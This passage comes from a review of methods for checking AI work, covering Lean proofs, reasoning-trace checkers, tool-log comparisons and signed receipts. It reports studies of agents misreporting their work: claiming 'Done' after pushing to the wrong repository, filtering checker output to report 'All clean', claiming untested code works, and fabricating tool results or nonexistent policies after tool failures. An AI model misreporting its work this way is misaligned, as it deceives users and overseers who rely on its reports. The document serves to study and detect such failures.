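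Some of the Lean code covers less than the manuscript it accompanies. According to Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees it beside a manuscript could easily assume that it does.

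The same difference matters for six papers that OpenAI posted in December 2026, which argue against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) cites a build report in which Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also argue that infinitely many exist, and readers have to judge that part from the papers.

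Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

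Suppose a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem omitted the requirement that the numbers be positive. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this faulty version, but it would accept a proof that the version is false. Someone could then announce that Lean had verified a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Every step of the proof would be valid, and the only mistake would be the missing requirement.

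In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built several small files to show what automatic checks miss. One defines prime numbers without requiring them to be at least 2, then proves that 1 is prime. Another proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only element is 0, so 4 and 5 are equal. Both files passed Lean's own checks and nanoda's, and a person has to read the definitions to find the problem. Automatic checks do catch cruder tricks, such as adding 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom or switching off the kernel.

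The usual remedy is to have an expert read the formal statement and every definition it uses. This is often far less work than reading the proof, especially when the definitions come from Mathlib, which human experts have reviewed. Reviewers can also test a new definition on easy cases. Testing Sonny's definition on the number 1 before anyone used it would have exposed the error.

A tool called comparator checks that a submitted proof uses only permitted axioms and establishes the statement a reviewer has supplied in a separate file. Lean (2026) recommends it for checking proofs that might be dishonest. Comparator cannot check whether the reviewer supplied the right statement.

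Checking a formal statement gets much harder when the statement is enormous. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

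He thinks Axiom's proof is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A mistake in the list would probably make the classification false, and then no valid proof would exist. This is a good argument against errors that make the statement false, but a weaker one against errors that make it easier to prove, such as a definition that accidentally excludes some of the groups the theorem is supposed to classify.

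### Running a reasoning trace like a program

Most reasoning that people want to check isn't written in Lean, so researchers have tried to translate ordinary traces into a form that programs can test. In this approach, language models handle only the parts that programs can't test, rather than judging every step in prose.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as a series of changes to a state, which is a list of variables and their values. For example, a robot starts at position (3, 4), and a move north adds 1 to the second coordinate. If the trace puts the robot at (3, 6) after one move north, a program recomputes the position as (3, 5) and reports the incorrect step.

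Each step in the trace makes a claim and lists the earlier facts or claims it relies on. A program checks these references, the arithmetic and any rules written as formulas, such as a ban on entering position (2, 3). Another language model judges what the program can't, such as whether a story implies that one person is another's grandson. If the trace fails, the original model receives the errors and tries again, for at most five rounds.

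Zhong and colleagues tested this on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on tasks that involve planning a robot's route and working out family relationships. The table shows the share of problems a Qwen reasoning model answered correctly. In the self-questioning method, the model writes and answers questions to check its draft.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Planning | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
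| Model alone | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Self-questioning | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The AIME gain is only two problems, from 25 to 27. The planning gain is much more convincing, but exact checks account for only a small part of it. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the exact checks of calculations and rules with a language model's judgement, average planning success fell from about 90% to 87%, still far above the 60% for the model alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from breaking the reasoning into steps and giving the model feedback and more attempts.

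The share of a task that exact checks can cover also varies widely. A program could check 80.7% of the calculations on AIME but only 2.8% on the kinship task. In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. Lean's kernel gives a far stronger guarantee about the proofs it accepts.

The translation can introduce errors. To stop a bad trace from bringing in convenient facts, one language model first extracts the facts and rules from the question without seeing the trace. But in the next stage, the translator's instructions are to add any further assumptions that appear in the trace. This seems to undo the first stage's protection, because the system could then check later steps against a false assumption.

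### Translating reasoning into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, translate each step into a logical formula and use an automatic solver to test whether it follows. In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. A model has to decide whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and the check proceeds as follows:

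1. A language model turns the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" into the formula age ≤ 18.
2. The solver finds that the earlier formulas neither imply nor contradict it, since they give only his birth year.
3. The language model proposes a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The solver confirms that the step now follows.
4. The rule for the benefit comes from the document, and the solver derives that Charlie qualifies.

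If the system finds no suitable premise, it marks the step as ungrounded. Another language model can judge whether the source supports each premise, or whether a common-sense premise is acceptable.

The list of premises may be the most useful output. In the example of the 5.8-point gain, a solver couldn't derive an improvement from two scores without the premise that both systems answered the same questions. If that premise were written down, the reader would know exactly what to check. But the language model might supply the premise as common sense even when it is false.

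Feng and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. The last column below follows from their other figures.

| Test set | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

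A pass is informative on the logic puzzles, but on biomedical questions it hardly changes the chance that the answer is right. Most traces outside the puzzles fail even though their answers are correct, so a failure usually means the system couldn't verify the reasoning.

Feng and colleagues also let the model revise failed traces using the solver's feedback. The share of traces that the system could verify rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two points on every test set and fell slightly on the puzzles.

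An example in the paper shows how a formula can differ from its prose. Feng and colleagues write that if the trace had given Charlie's age as "at most 15", the system would report a contradiction with the premise about ages. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with an age of at most 15, so the solver would find the step unsupported. A human reader knows that someone born in 2005 turns 18 in 2023, but the formula leaves out the lower limit.

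Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee correct translations or true premises. The language model acting as judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises taken from documents as supported by those documents, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. A premise can be false even if the document fully supports it. If the age limit for the benefit has dropped to 16 since the document was written, the solver will still derive that Charlie qualifies, because it uses the document's rule without checking whether it is true.

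## Do the tool records match what the model says it did?

Many agents leave a log of what their tools did. A checker can compare this log with the agent's own report, and the two can disagree in several ways.

| Mismatch | What the agent reports | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| A call that never happened | It searched the inbox and found three emails | No search |
| A wrong count or value | The to-do list has 14 items | Ten to-do files |
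| A false absence | The search found nothing | A search with three results |
| An inference presented as a reading | Alice is worried about the deadline | Emails that mention the deadline but no worry |
| A test that was not run | The finished program works | Runs of earlier versions only |

The email examples follow Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), and the to-do list comes from a real coding session. The untested program comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

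### Real reports by coding agents

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's records didn't support. They call such claims "unfaithful", but the term here doesn't refer to whether a source influenced the answer.

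They also sorted 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 13 of these misstated which actions had happened or what a particular action had changed, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". In another, a plugin passed a startup test that used a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try.

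The log entries in these cases were real, so a checker that looked only for missing calls would have found nothing wrong. But the mix of errors may partly reflect what users notice, because a developer will soon see that a plugin hangs but may never find out that an agent invented a test run.

Yang and colleagues then built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the log and a guide to these kinds of error. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team wrote the guide and labelled the test reports, so some of the improvement may come from the detector learning the team's standards. In one false alarm, the detector flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because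 nobody had confirmed the file existed. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

Current coding agents rarely seem to take an obvious shortcut and then claim to have finished the job. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small repositories that offered a tempting shortcut. Most combinations had no runs out of 12 in which the agent took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. But an agent that did this 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of not doing it in 12 runs.

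### Results from tools that never ran

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on tasks involving simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops, and counted how often they reported a tool's result without running any tool. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and a small Qwen model to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 38.5%. These rates are lower bounds because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged as fabrications. Most of the models are old.

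The software around the models caused much of the problem. Some models wrote a tool request and a final answer together, without waiting for the result. The software accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call, so any tool result in the answer was the model's prediction. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. The rates therefore describe each model combined with this software.

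Scoring only the final answer can hide the problem. The benchmark's reference answers were descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and a simple text comparison marked 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct. When Gurram used a program to check the calls, their inputs and the reported values, the figure fell to 5.6%.

These tools were simulated, and models might have behaved differently with real ones. To check, Gurram ran four OpenAI models on 80 other tasks, once with simulated tools and once with real web search, code execution and file access. The models gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.6 points lower with real tools to 1.2 points higher. That is within the 10-point margin the study set in advance for calling the two equivalent, though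 the margin is generous for a rate this low. GPT-4.1 on its own didn't meet the standard; its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools.

A log can also record a real call with the wrong inputs. In another experiment, Gurram changed one input of the first tool call before it ran, such as replacing London with Manchester. When the altered call ran without errors, the models gave wrong answers on 67% of the tasks they had answered correctly without the change. If a model reports Manchester's temperature as London's, the number will match the tool's output, so a checker also has to compare the call's inputs with the user's request.

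### When a tool returns nothing useful

Sometimes the agent makes the correct tool call but the tool fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash requests such as finding an account balance and made every tool return an unusable result. In 14.1% of cases, the model presented a value the result didn't support or gave a false reason for declining, such as a company policy that didn't exist.

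The failure rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported an error. The model never gave a dishonest answer when it did, but gave one 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Some of these answers may not have misled anyone, because the study also counts as dishonest an answer that repeats the unusable text as though it were the balance.

Requiring the model to begin with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED lowered the dishonest share to 0.87%. But every tool failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction also makes a model reject good results.

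Partial tool results are harder to deal with. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents often accepted a plausible fragment without trying again. DeepSeek, which fabricated least overall, still did so in 27.2% of the runs where a tool returned only part of the data. An automated monitor missed most of the fabrications based on truncated data because the answers matched what the agent had received.

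### Ten claimed code fixes

One way to check a claim that code has been fixed is to look at the code. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, did this for ten fixes announced on AITRAP, a platform used by 19 AI agents. They found the protective code in the named file for six of the fixes, and elsewhere in the code they searched for two more. They conclude that nobody should accept such an announcement without checking it.

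That is sensible advice, but the sample is only ten claims, and the four failures are weaker evidence than they look. For two of them, the code was in a different file from the one named. For the third, the file name was right, but the file was in a folder that the search didn't cover. For the fourth, the file name was right and the search covered the file, and Lei and Lei can't reconstruct why their check failed the claim. The code was therefore found somewhere for all ten claims, and the clearest errors were two wrong file names.

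One of the researchers also operates the account that announced the fixes, so the study is weak evidence of how often language models misreport their work. The researchers checked only that the code was present, not whether it worked.

### Signed tool receipts

Basu proposes a system called NabaOS to catch many of these mismatches automatically. It works as follows when a user asks an agent to look for emails from Alice:

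1. The software around the model runs the email search.
2. It creates a receipt containing an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, key facts such as the sender, and the time. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. It gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, a direct reading, an inference, an absence or a statement from an outside source. It also names the receipt behind each claim.
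5. A program checks the signature and compares the claims with the receipt. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the count.
6. The user sees the answer with a rating of how well the receipts support it.

The model can't create a valid receipt for a tool call that never happened, because it doesn't have the secret key. However, the receipts are signed with an HMAC, which, unlike a public-key signature, uses the same key for signing and checking. An outsider can't check a receipt without the key, and anyone who has it can forge receipts. A company could use the system to catch its own model's mistakes, but the receipts alone wouldn't convince a customer who distrusted the company.

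The paper's printed signature formula also leaves out the number of results and the key facts, although the paper says that changing the number would invalidate the signature. If the software follows the formula, somebody with access to the stored receipt could change the recorded count from three emails to five and the signature would still pass. A checker who also had the original output could catch this by counting the emails, because the signature covers the output's hash. Adding the missing fields to the formula would fix this.

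Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 without, in four languages.

| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct reading | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

It also flagged 4% of the answers without errors. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and the average of their detection rates is 87%. A lookup should catch every reference to a receipt that doesn't exist, so even 94.2% is lower than you would expect from the design.

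These were simple errors made by editing correct answers, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Real agents may make subtler ones, as the coding reports suggest. The system also relies on the model to label its own claims. If a model labels its guess about Alice's feelings as a direct reading, the program can only compare it roughly with the facts in the receipt. Between 8% and 15% of answers lacked the required labels, depending on the model, and the system treats those answers as having no evidence.

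### Making the checker point to an event

A language model that checks an agent's work can make the same kinds of mistake as the agent. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron, which is meant to prevent this by requiring the checker to show where it found each piece of evidence.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replies that it has updated the report. One requirement is that the Amazon total in the report match the account data. A model acting as investigator searches the log and the saved files, then submits each finding with its type and exact location. It reports that the saved Amazon total is $1,147, but the account data gave $1,832.48.

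A separate verifier fetches the content at each cited location. A program checks exact claims, such as whether a stored value is $20,000. For claims that need interpretation, another model receives only the claim and the cited content, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't affect its judgment. If the verifier can't find the source, it rejects the finding. The investigator must cite verified findings to conclude that the requirement failed, and the system stores those findings with the verdict for a person to review.

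One log entry can show that the agent sent an email, but checking a claim that it never sent one means looking at every entry. Sauron therefore checks a claim that the agent never used a tool against all the recorded tool calls. It doesn't accept a search by the investigator that finds nothing as proof, because the search may have used the wrong words or covered only part of the log. Even the full check shows only that the log contains no call to that tool, so the agent might still have sent the email another way, such as through a script.

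NabaOS uses a weaker test for claims that something is absent. It checks only that the tool call the model cites returned no results. If an agent misspelled Alice's name in a search and found nothing, its claim that she had sent no emails would pass.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of recorded sessions, each pair having one session with a planted fault and one without. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean sessions. Two other checkers that received the full log detected 74% and 84% of the faults, with false alarms on 7% and 13% of the clean sessions. Access to the log therefore did not ensure reliable detection, even though each test asked a single question aimed at the planted fault, which told the checkers what to look for.

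Results were much lower on TRAIL, a set of real agent errors that people had marked in logs. Sauron found 73% of the error locations in general research tasks and 43% in coding tasks. It identified both the location and the type of error for 44% of errors in the research tasks and 10% in the coding tasks.

Sauron was much more accurate on ordinary personal-assistant tasks, mostly because it read the log. On one test set, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. Removing access to the log lowered the score by 0.15, while removing the verification step lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Verification may matter more when an agent is trying to fool its checker, but the researchers haven't tested this with agents trained to do so.

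### Turning a coding session into a graph

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that turns a coding agent's session into a graph, so that a reviewer can start from a claim and follow links back to the evidence without reading the whole log.

The bottom layer consists of messages, tool calls and results that an ordinary program copies from the session log. A language model builds everything above it, grouping the records into pieces of evidence and the evidence into phases such as inspecting data or running tests, and adding links such as "uses", "checked by" and "supports". A "supports" link is therefore the model's opinion that one thing supports another. Kim and colleagues warn that these groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and their interface lets reviewers open the original records.

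Two sessions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex illustrate the tool. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, and the graph linked the failure to the repair, the successful second run and the final plot.

In the other example, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The first tests passed before the agent had added code to handle missing nodes. It then added another test and ran the tests again, but its final report mentioned only one passing run. A reviewer can use the graph to see which test covered which part of the function, which they couldn't learn from a claim that the tests passed.

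These examples show that the tool can build a useful graph from a real session. The researchers didn't measure how often the links are right or whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than with the log.

### When the record itself misleads

All these methods compare the agent's claims with what the tools returned, but a tool's output can misrepresent what the tool did. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes a script that could end with the message "all tests clean" even though a required program was missing and no test had run.

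An agent can also make its own record misleading. In a session studied by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left one line, with a count of 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) gives several examples of misleading tool output from a research assistant for a historical archive. In one, a user asked for documents from 1920, and the search tool fetched at most 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772 from that year. The search worked as designed, but neither the agent nor anyone checking its answer against the output could detect that 4,752 documents were missing.

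Jeffries tested how much the wording matters. For 40 searches, he wrote one version of the output that left out important facts and another that stated them. Three models answered questions from each version five times, giving 1,200 answers. The table shows how often they made claims the evidence couldn't support. It excludes eight searches used to refine the grading.

| What the misleading output left out | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
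|---|---|---|
| The tool had searched only part of the text | 100% | 8% |
| There were more results | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Clearer wording hardly helped with identifiers. The user asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool's output contained only a document number, and the models usually gave that instead. Nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item, so looking up the wrong number produced no error. The tool would have to reject the wrong kind of number.

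Jeffries then asked three models to check false answers against both versions of the output. For the first three kinds of omission, the models accepted all 90 answers when the output had the misleading wording and rejected the same 90 when it had the clear wording.

Some of these acceptances were reasonable judgements of whether the output supported the claim. In one case, the tool reported that it had searched the full text when it had stopped after a million characters, so its output supported the false claim that a word was absent. A signed receipt wouldn't have helped with the 1920 search either, because it would have recorded 20 results, matching the agent's count.

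Asking the checkers whether an answer was correct, rather than whether it was supported, made no difference on its own. In a further test with 46 false answers written by agents, the checkers accepted 96% when asked about support and 98% when asked about correctness. When they also received the missing facts, they still accepted 61% as supported but none as correct.

The experiment doesn't show how common misleading outputs are, because Jeffries chose searches known to cause trouble. Unlike in normal use, the agents also couldn't search again. The clear versions often included instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a word was absent, so the added facts may not account for the whole improvement.

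Finding these faults requires comparing a tool's output with its code, so an outsider who has only the log can't do it. Jeffries wrote instructions for coding agents to make this comparison, and two agents found both of the known faults still present in the archive system, along with 12 new ones. The same instructions uncovered a fault in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, where a tool reported messages as not found when it hadn't searched far enough back to find them. The developers accepted a fix.

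## What must be recorded so that someone else can repeat the check?

Suppose an agent reports that a baseline scores 52.3 and cites the paper it read. A month later, a new version of the paper corrects the score to 53.2. Anyone who opens the paper after that will think the agent misread it, unless somebody recorded which version the agent read.

To repeat a check, other people need the records the first checker used. They also need to know that those records belong together, because a genuine citation and a genuine log may come from different claims, runs or source versions.

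Hu and colleagues propose receipts meant to rule this out. These connect each claim to the cited passage and to everything the agent did before making the claim, whereas each of Basu's receipts covers a single tool call. A later checker can then repeat the check on the stored records without having the model generate anything.

### What a claim's receipt contains

In this invented example, the agent's final answer is "The baseline scores 52.3. The method scores 58.1." The table describes the receipt for the first claim.

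| Field | In the example | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the claim | Event 7 in the log, characters 0 to 24 of the answer, and a hash of the claim | It cuts those characters out of the logged answer and compares them with the claim |
| Source passage | The paper's identifier, where the passage starts and ends, its exact wording and a hash | It reads the same stretch of the stored paper and compares the wording and hash |
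| Ordered events | A hash of all the events up to and including the answer | It recomputes the hash from the stored log |
| Source version | Version 1 of the paper, which the agent had permission to read | It compares the version with the run's manifest, a file listing the sources and settings |
| Joint hash | One hash computed from the other fields | It recomputes the hash |

The joint hash holds the receipt together:

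joint hash = SHA-256(label + log hash + claim hash + claim position + hash of the source references + hash of the manifest)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the label is fixed text that keeps these hashes distinct from those of other systems. If someone attaches the receipt to the second claim, the wording and position change, so the recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. The software must also write the log in one fixed format, because extra spaces would change the hash even if the events were the same.

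None of these hashes uses a secret key, so someone who can replace all the files can also recompute the hashes, and the false set will pass. The scheme therefore works only if a copy of the hashes is kept where that person can't change it, such as with an outside auditor or in a signed public log.

### Seven properties, and what happens without them

Hu and colleagues break the scheme into seven properties, each with its own check. They tested each check by making alterations it should expose, first with all seven checks running and then with that one switched off.

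| Property | Alteration it should expose | Detected with all seven | Detected without this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim appears at the recorded place in the output | A receipt moved to another claim | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| The passage appears in the stored source | A different passage | 100% | 3.9% |
| The events are in their original order | Rearranged events | 100% | 2.3% |
| The agent had no access to the answer key | Correct answers leaked into the run | 100% | 1.6% |
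| A fresh program can repeat the check from the stored files | Stored files that no longer agree | 99.2% | 4.7% |
| Running the agent again gives the same log | A new run that departs from the old one | 98.4% | 6.3% |
| The source is the version the agent was allowed to see and saw | A different version | 100% | 2.3% |

These collapses are largely built into the test, since switching off the check for rearranged events lets rearranged events through. The useful finding is that none of the other six checks catches the errors that the disabled check would have caught. A system that hashes everything except the source version therefore can't rely on its other hashes to detect an outdated source. The answer-key property matters only in benchmarks, where an answer key exists.

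In the main substitution test, the researchers replaced a claim, passage, log or source version in valid receipts with one from elsewhere. The verifier detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. Exact comparisons shouldn't make mistakes, so the five misses probably came from faults in the software or the test rather than a limit of the method.

Simpler records did much worse. When citations and a log were stored separately, a checker noticed only 18% of the claims that had been moved. Adding a shared run number helped catch 95% of swaps between runs, but it raised detection of moved claims only to 23%. A run number can show that a citation and a log come from the same run, but a run may contain dozens of claims, and the number doesn't show which one the citation belongs to.

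A complete receipt is almost no evidence that a passage supports a claim. In the small test described earlier, a simple word-matching rule accepted all 16 unsupported claims. In a larger test of 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged, accepting every claim with a valid receipt would have passed 99% of the supported claims and 94% of the unsupported ones. A stricter rule that also compared numbers, names, dates and opposites accepted only 7% of the unsupported claims, but it rejected 15% of the supported ones.

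The basic test of the receipt software was also very easy. For each of 128 questions, the researchers used the title of the top-ranked document as both the claim and the answer, so the claim was certain to appear in its source. All 128 receipts passed every check, including the word-matching rule, even though only 10 of the titles matched the answer key.

These results come from the version of the paper titled *Actions with Receipts*. The paper is now listed as *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs*, so the figures in the later version may differ.

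### When does a record contain enough?

A receipt can tie records together perfectly and still leave out something the claim depends on. *ClaimReceipt* gives an exact test for this, called sufficiency. A record is sufficient for a claim if, for any two possible runs,

same record ⇒ same truth value for the claim

The paper applies the test to simulated hotel sales between two AI agents. The buyer's gain from a sale is the private value the buyer places on the room, minus the price and the value of the buyer's best alternative. Suppose two runs produce identical transcripts, in which the seller offers a room for $150 and the buyer accepts. The best alternative is worth nothing in both runs. In the first run, the buyer privately values the room at $200 and gains $50. In the second run, the buyer values it at $140 and loses $10.

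The claim "the buyer gained from this sale" is true in the first run and false in the second. The two transcripts are the same, so nobody can tell from them whether the claim is true. To check it, a reader also needs the record to include the private value and the value of the alternative.

The reported gain of 5.8 points on MATH also can't be checked from the two scores alone, because a fair comparison and a comparison between different test sets could produce the same two numbers. Li and Song's proof about missing evidence likewise relies on two cases that look identical to the checker. By the same reasoning, a record is sufficient only if it preserves the differences between runs that would change the claim.

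*ClaimReceipt* applies the test to 12 types of claim, including whether a sale went through, how much each side gained, and whether two versions of an experiment differed only in the rule under study. Final scores, full transcripts and ordinary signed logs each settle none of the 12. A receipt for a single sale settles six if an auditor can read the private data. The complete set of records settles all 12.

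The full score is unsurprising because the researchers designed the records for those 12 claims. The zeros depend on a strict standard. Most people would accept a transcript as evidence that a sale went through, but the paper requires a checker to recompute the buyer's decision in case the recorded outcome is wrong. Under a looser standard, transcripts would settle some of the claims, though they still wouldn't show the buyer's gain.

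### "Inconclusive" as a verdict

A checker that can only pass or fail a claim has to misdescribe missing evidence. *ClaimReceipt* therefore uses three verdicts: pass, invalid and inconclusive.

Two versions of the hotel experiment show the difference between an invalid comparison and an inconclusive one. Both tested guardrails, which are restrictions on what the agents may do. In the first version, sellers without guardrails offered complete packages, while sellers with guardrails offered a room plus optional extras. The verifier marked the comparison invalid because it mixed the effect of the guardrails with the effect of the offer format. In a later version with matching formats, the guardrails had an estimated effect of +37.6, with a 95% confidence interval from −34.2 to 109.3. This comparison was valid but didn't settle whether the effect was positive or negative, so the verdict was inconclusive.

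*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a tool for testing the claims in research papers that similarly distinguishes between claims that hold, claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that remain undecided. The tool returns a different numerical code for each outcome, so a program that runs it can distinguish an undecided claim from a confirmed one.

The third verdict can be abused. A company that holds evidence against its own claim could withhold it and receive "inconclusive" instead of "invalid". The verdict is safe only if the people relying on it treat an inconclusive claim as unproven.

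### Were any runs left out?

A team could evaluate its method 20 times and publish only the five highest scores. Even if each score came with a genuine log, a reader could confirm all five and still get a badly inflated idea of the method's performance. The published records are not the complete set, so they lack what *ClaimReceipt* calls coverage. To make coverage checkable, the team has to commit to a list of planned runs before it sees any results, so that a reader can tell if a run is missing.

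Linking the records in a hash chain doesn't reveal whether the last one has been removed. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so removing a record from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the last one leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

The researchers demonstrated this with 30 simulated sales, covering 15 buyers with guardrails and the same 15 without. Their software signed the list of planned sales and had an outside service timestamp it. Five milliseconds later, the software issued the first of 30 tickets, one to register each planned sale. The buyers accepted 24 offers and rejected six. With all 30 records present, the verifier confirmed coverage.

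The researchers then withheld the last record. The other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the verifier compared them with the list and returned "inconclusive" for coverage. It also did not approve a summary of the results. It could still confirm that the two versions of the experiment had followed the same protocol.

In another test, the researchers supplied all 30 public records but withheld the private data. The coverage check passed this time, but all eight types of claim about individual sales became inconclusive, as they had predicted in a document fixed before the test. A complete set of records can therefore lack the contents needed to check a claim.

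Both tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they give little evidence of how well it would resist a dishonest operator. One operator held all the signing keys. The timestamp proves that the list existed before the registered sales began, but the operator could have tried the same experiment privately and registered it only after seeing a good result. An operator could also commit to ten different plans and later publish only the most flattering one. A public register of every plan would expose the unpublished plans but not the private trial.

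### The minimum to keep

The failures described so far suggest a minimum set of records, though not every claim needs all of them. A checker can confirm a quotation with little more than the claim and the source, but usually needs the whole set to check a claim that one method beats another.

| What to keep | Why a later checker needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim's exact wording and its place in the answer | Dropping a condition can change the verdict, and a receipt without a position can be moved to another claim |
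| The cited passage and a frozen copy of its source | The source may change or disappear, and other parts of it may limit the claim |
| Every tool call in order, with its inputs, full output and any error | A correct number may answer the wrong request, and filtered output can hide a failed test |
| The code, data and settings behind each number | Without them, nobody can recompute the number or tell whether two scores are comparable |
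| Any private values the claim depends on | Runs with identical transcripts can differ in these values |
| The standard of evidence and the exact checking method | The same citation can pass one audit and fail another |
| The list of planned runs, fixed in advance, with an outcome for each | Otherwise nobody can see that a run is missing |
| A hash or signature covering all of this, with a copy held by an outsider | Otherwise the operator can rewrite the records and recompute the hashes |

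*From Prose to Properties* gives an example of why a claim's exact wording matters. A paper claims that one measure predicts performance better than another on four named datasets. On a fifth dataset, the result reverses. The testing tool treats the reversal as a limit of the claim rather than a refutation, because the claim names only the other four datasets. If the stored version had left out those names, the same evidence would have refuted it.

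The reasoning trace isn't on the list because it isn't needed to check whether a source supports a claim or whether a tool ran. Researchers studying whether the model relied on its written steps do need the trace, and they must also be able to alter it and run the model again.

*ClaimReceipt* offers some evidence that none of the field groups in its list is redundant. The researchers removed each of the 13 groups in turn, and each removal left at least one claim unsettled. However, the test checked the software against the researchers' own table of what each claim depends on, and it doesn't rule out a smaller record that uses different fields.

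Recording the checking method helps only if other people can understand it. As a rough test, the researchers gave a language model their written rules and compared its verdicts on 11 test cases with their software's. Only three matched. The test was informal, and it was a second attempt because the model ran out of space on the first. The model may have misread the rules, but the researchers also found an ambiguity that could explain many of the errors. The rules didn't state whether each fault happened before or after the records were committed.

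### Frozen copies, copyright and privacy

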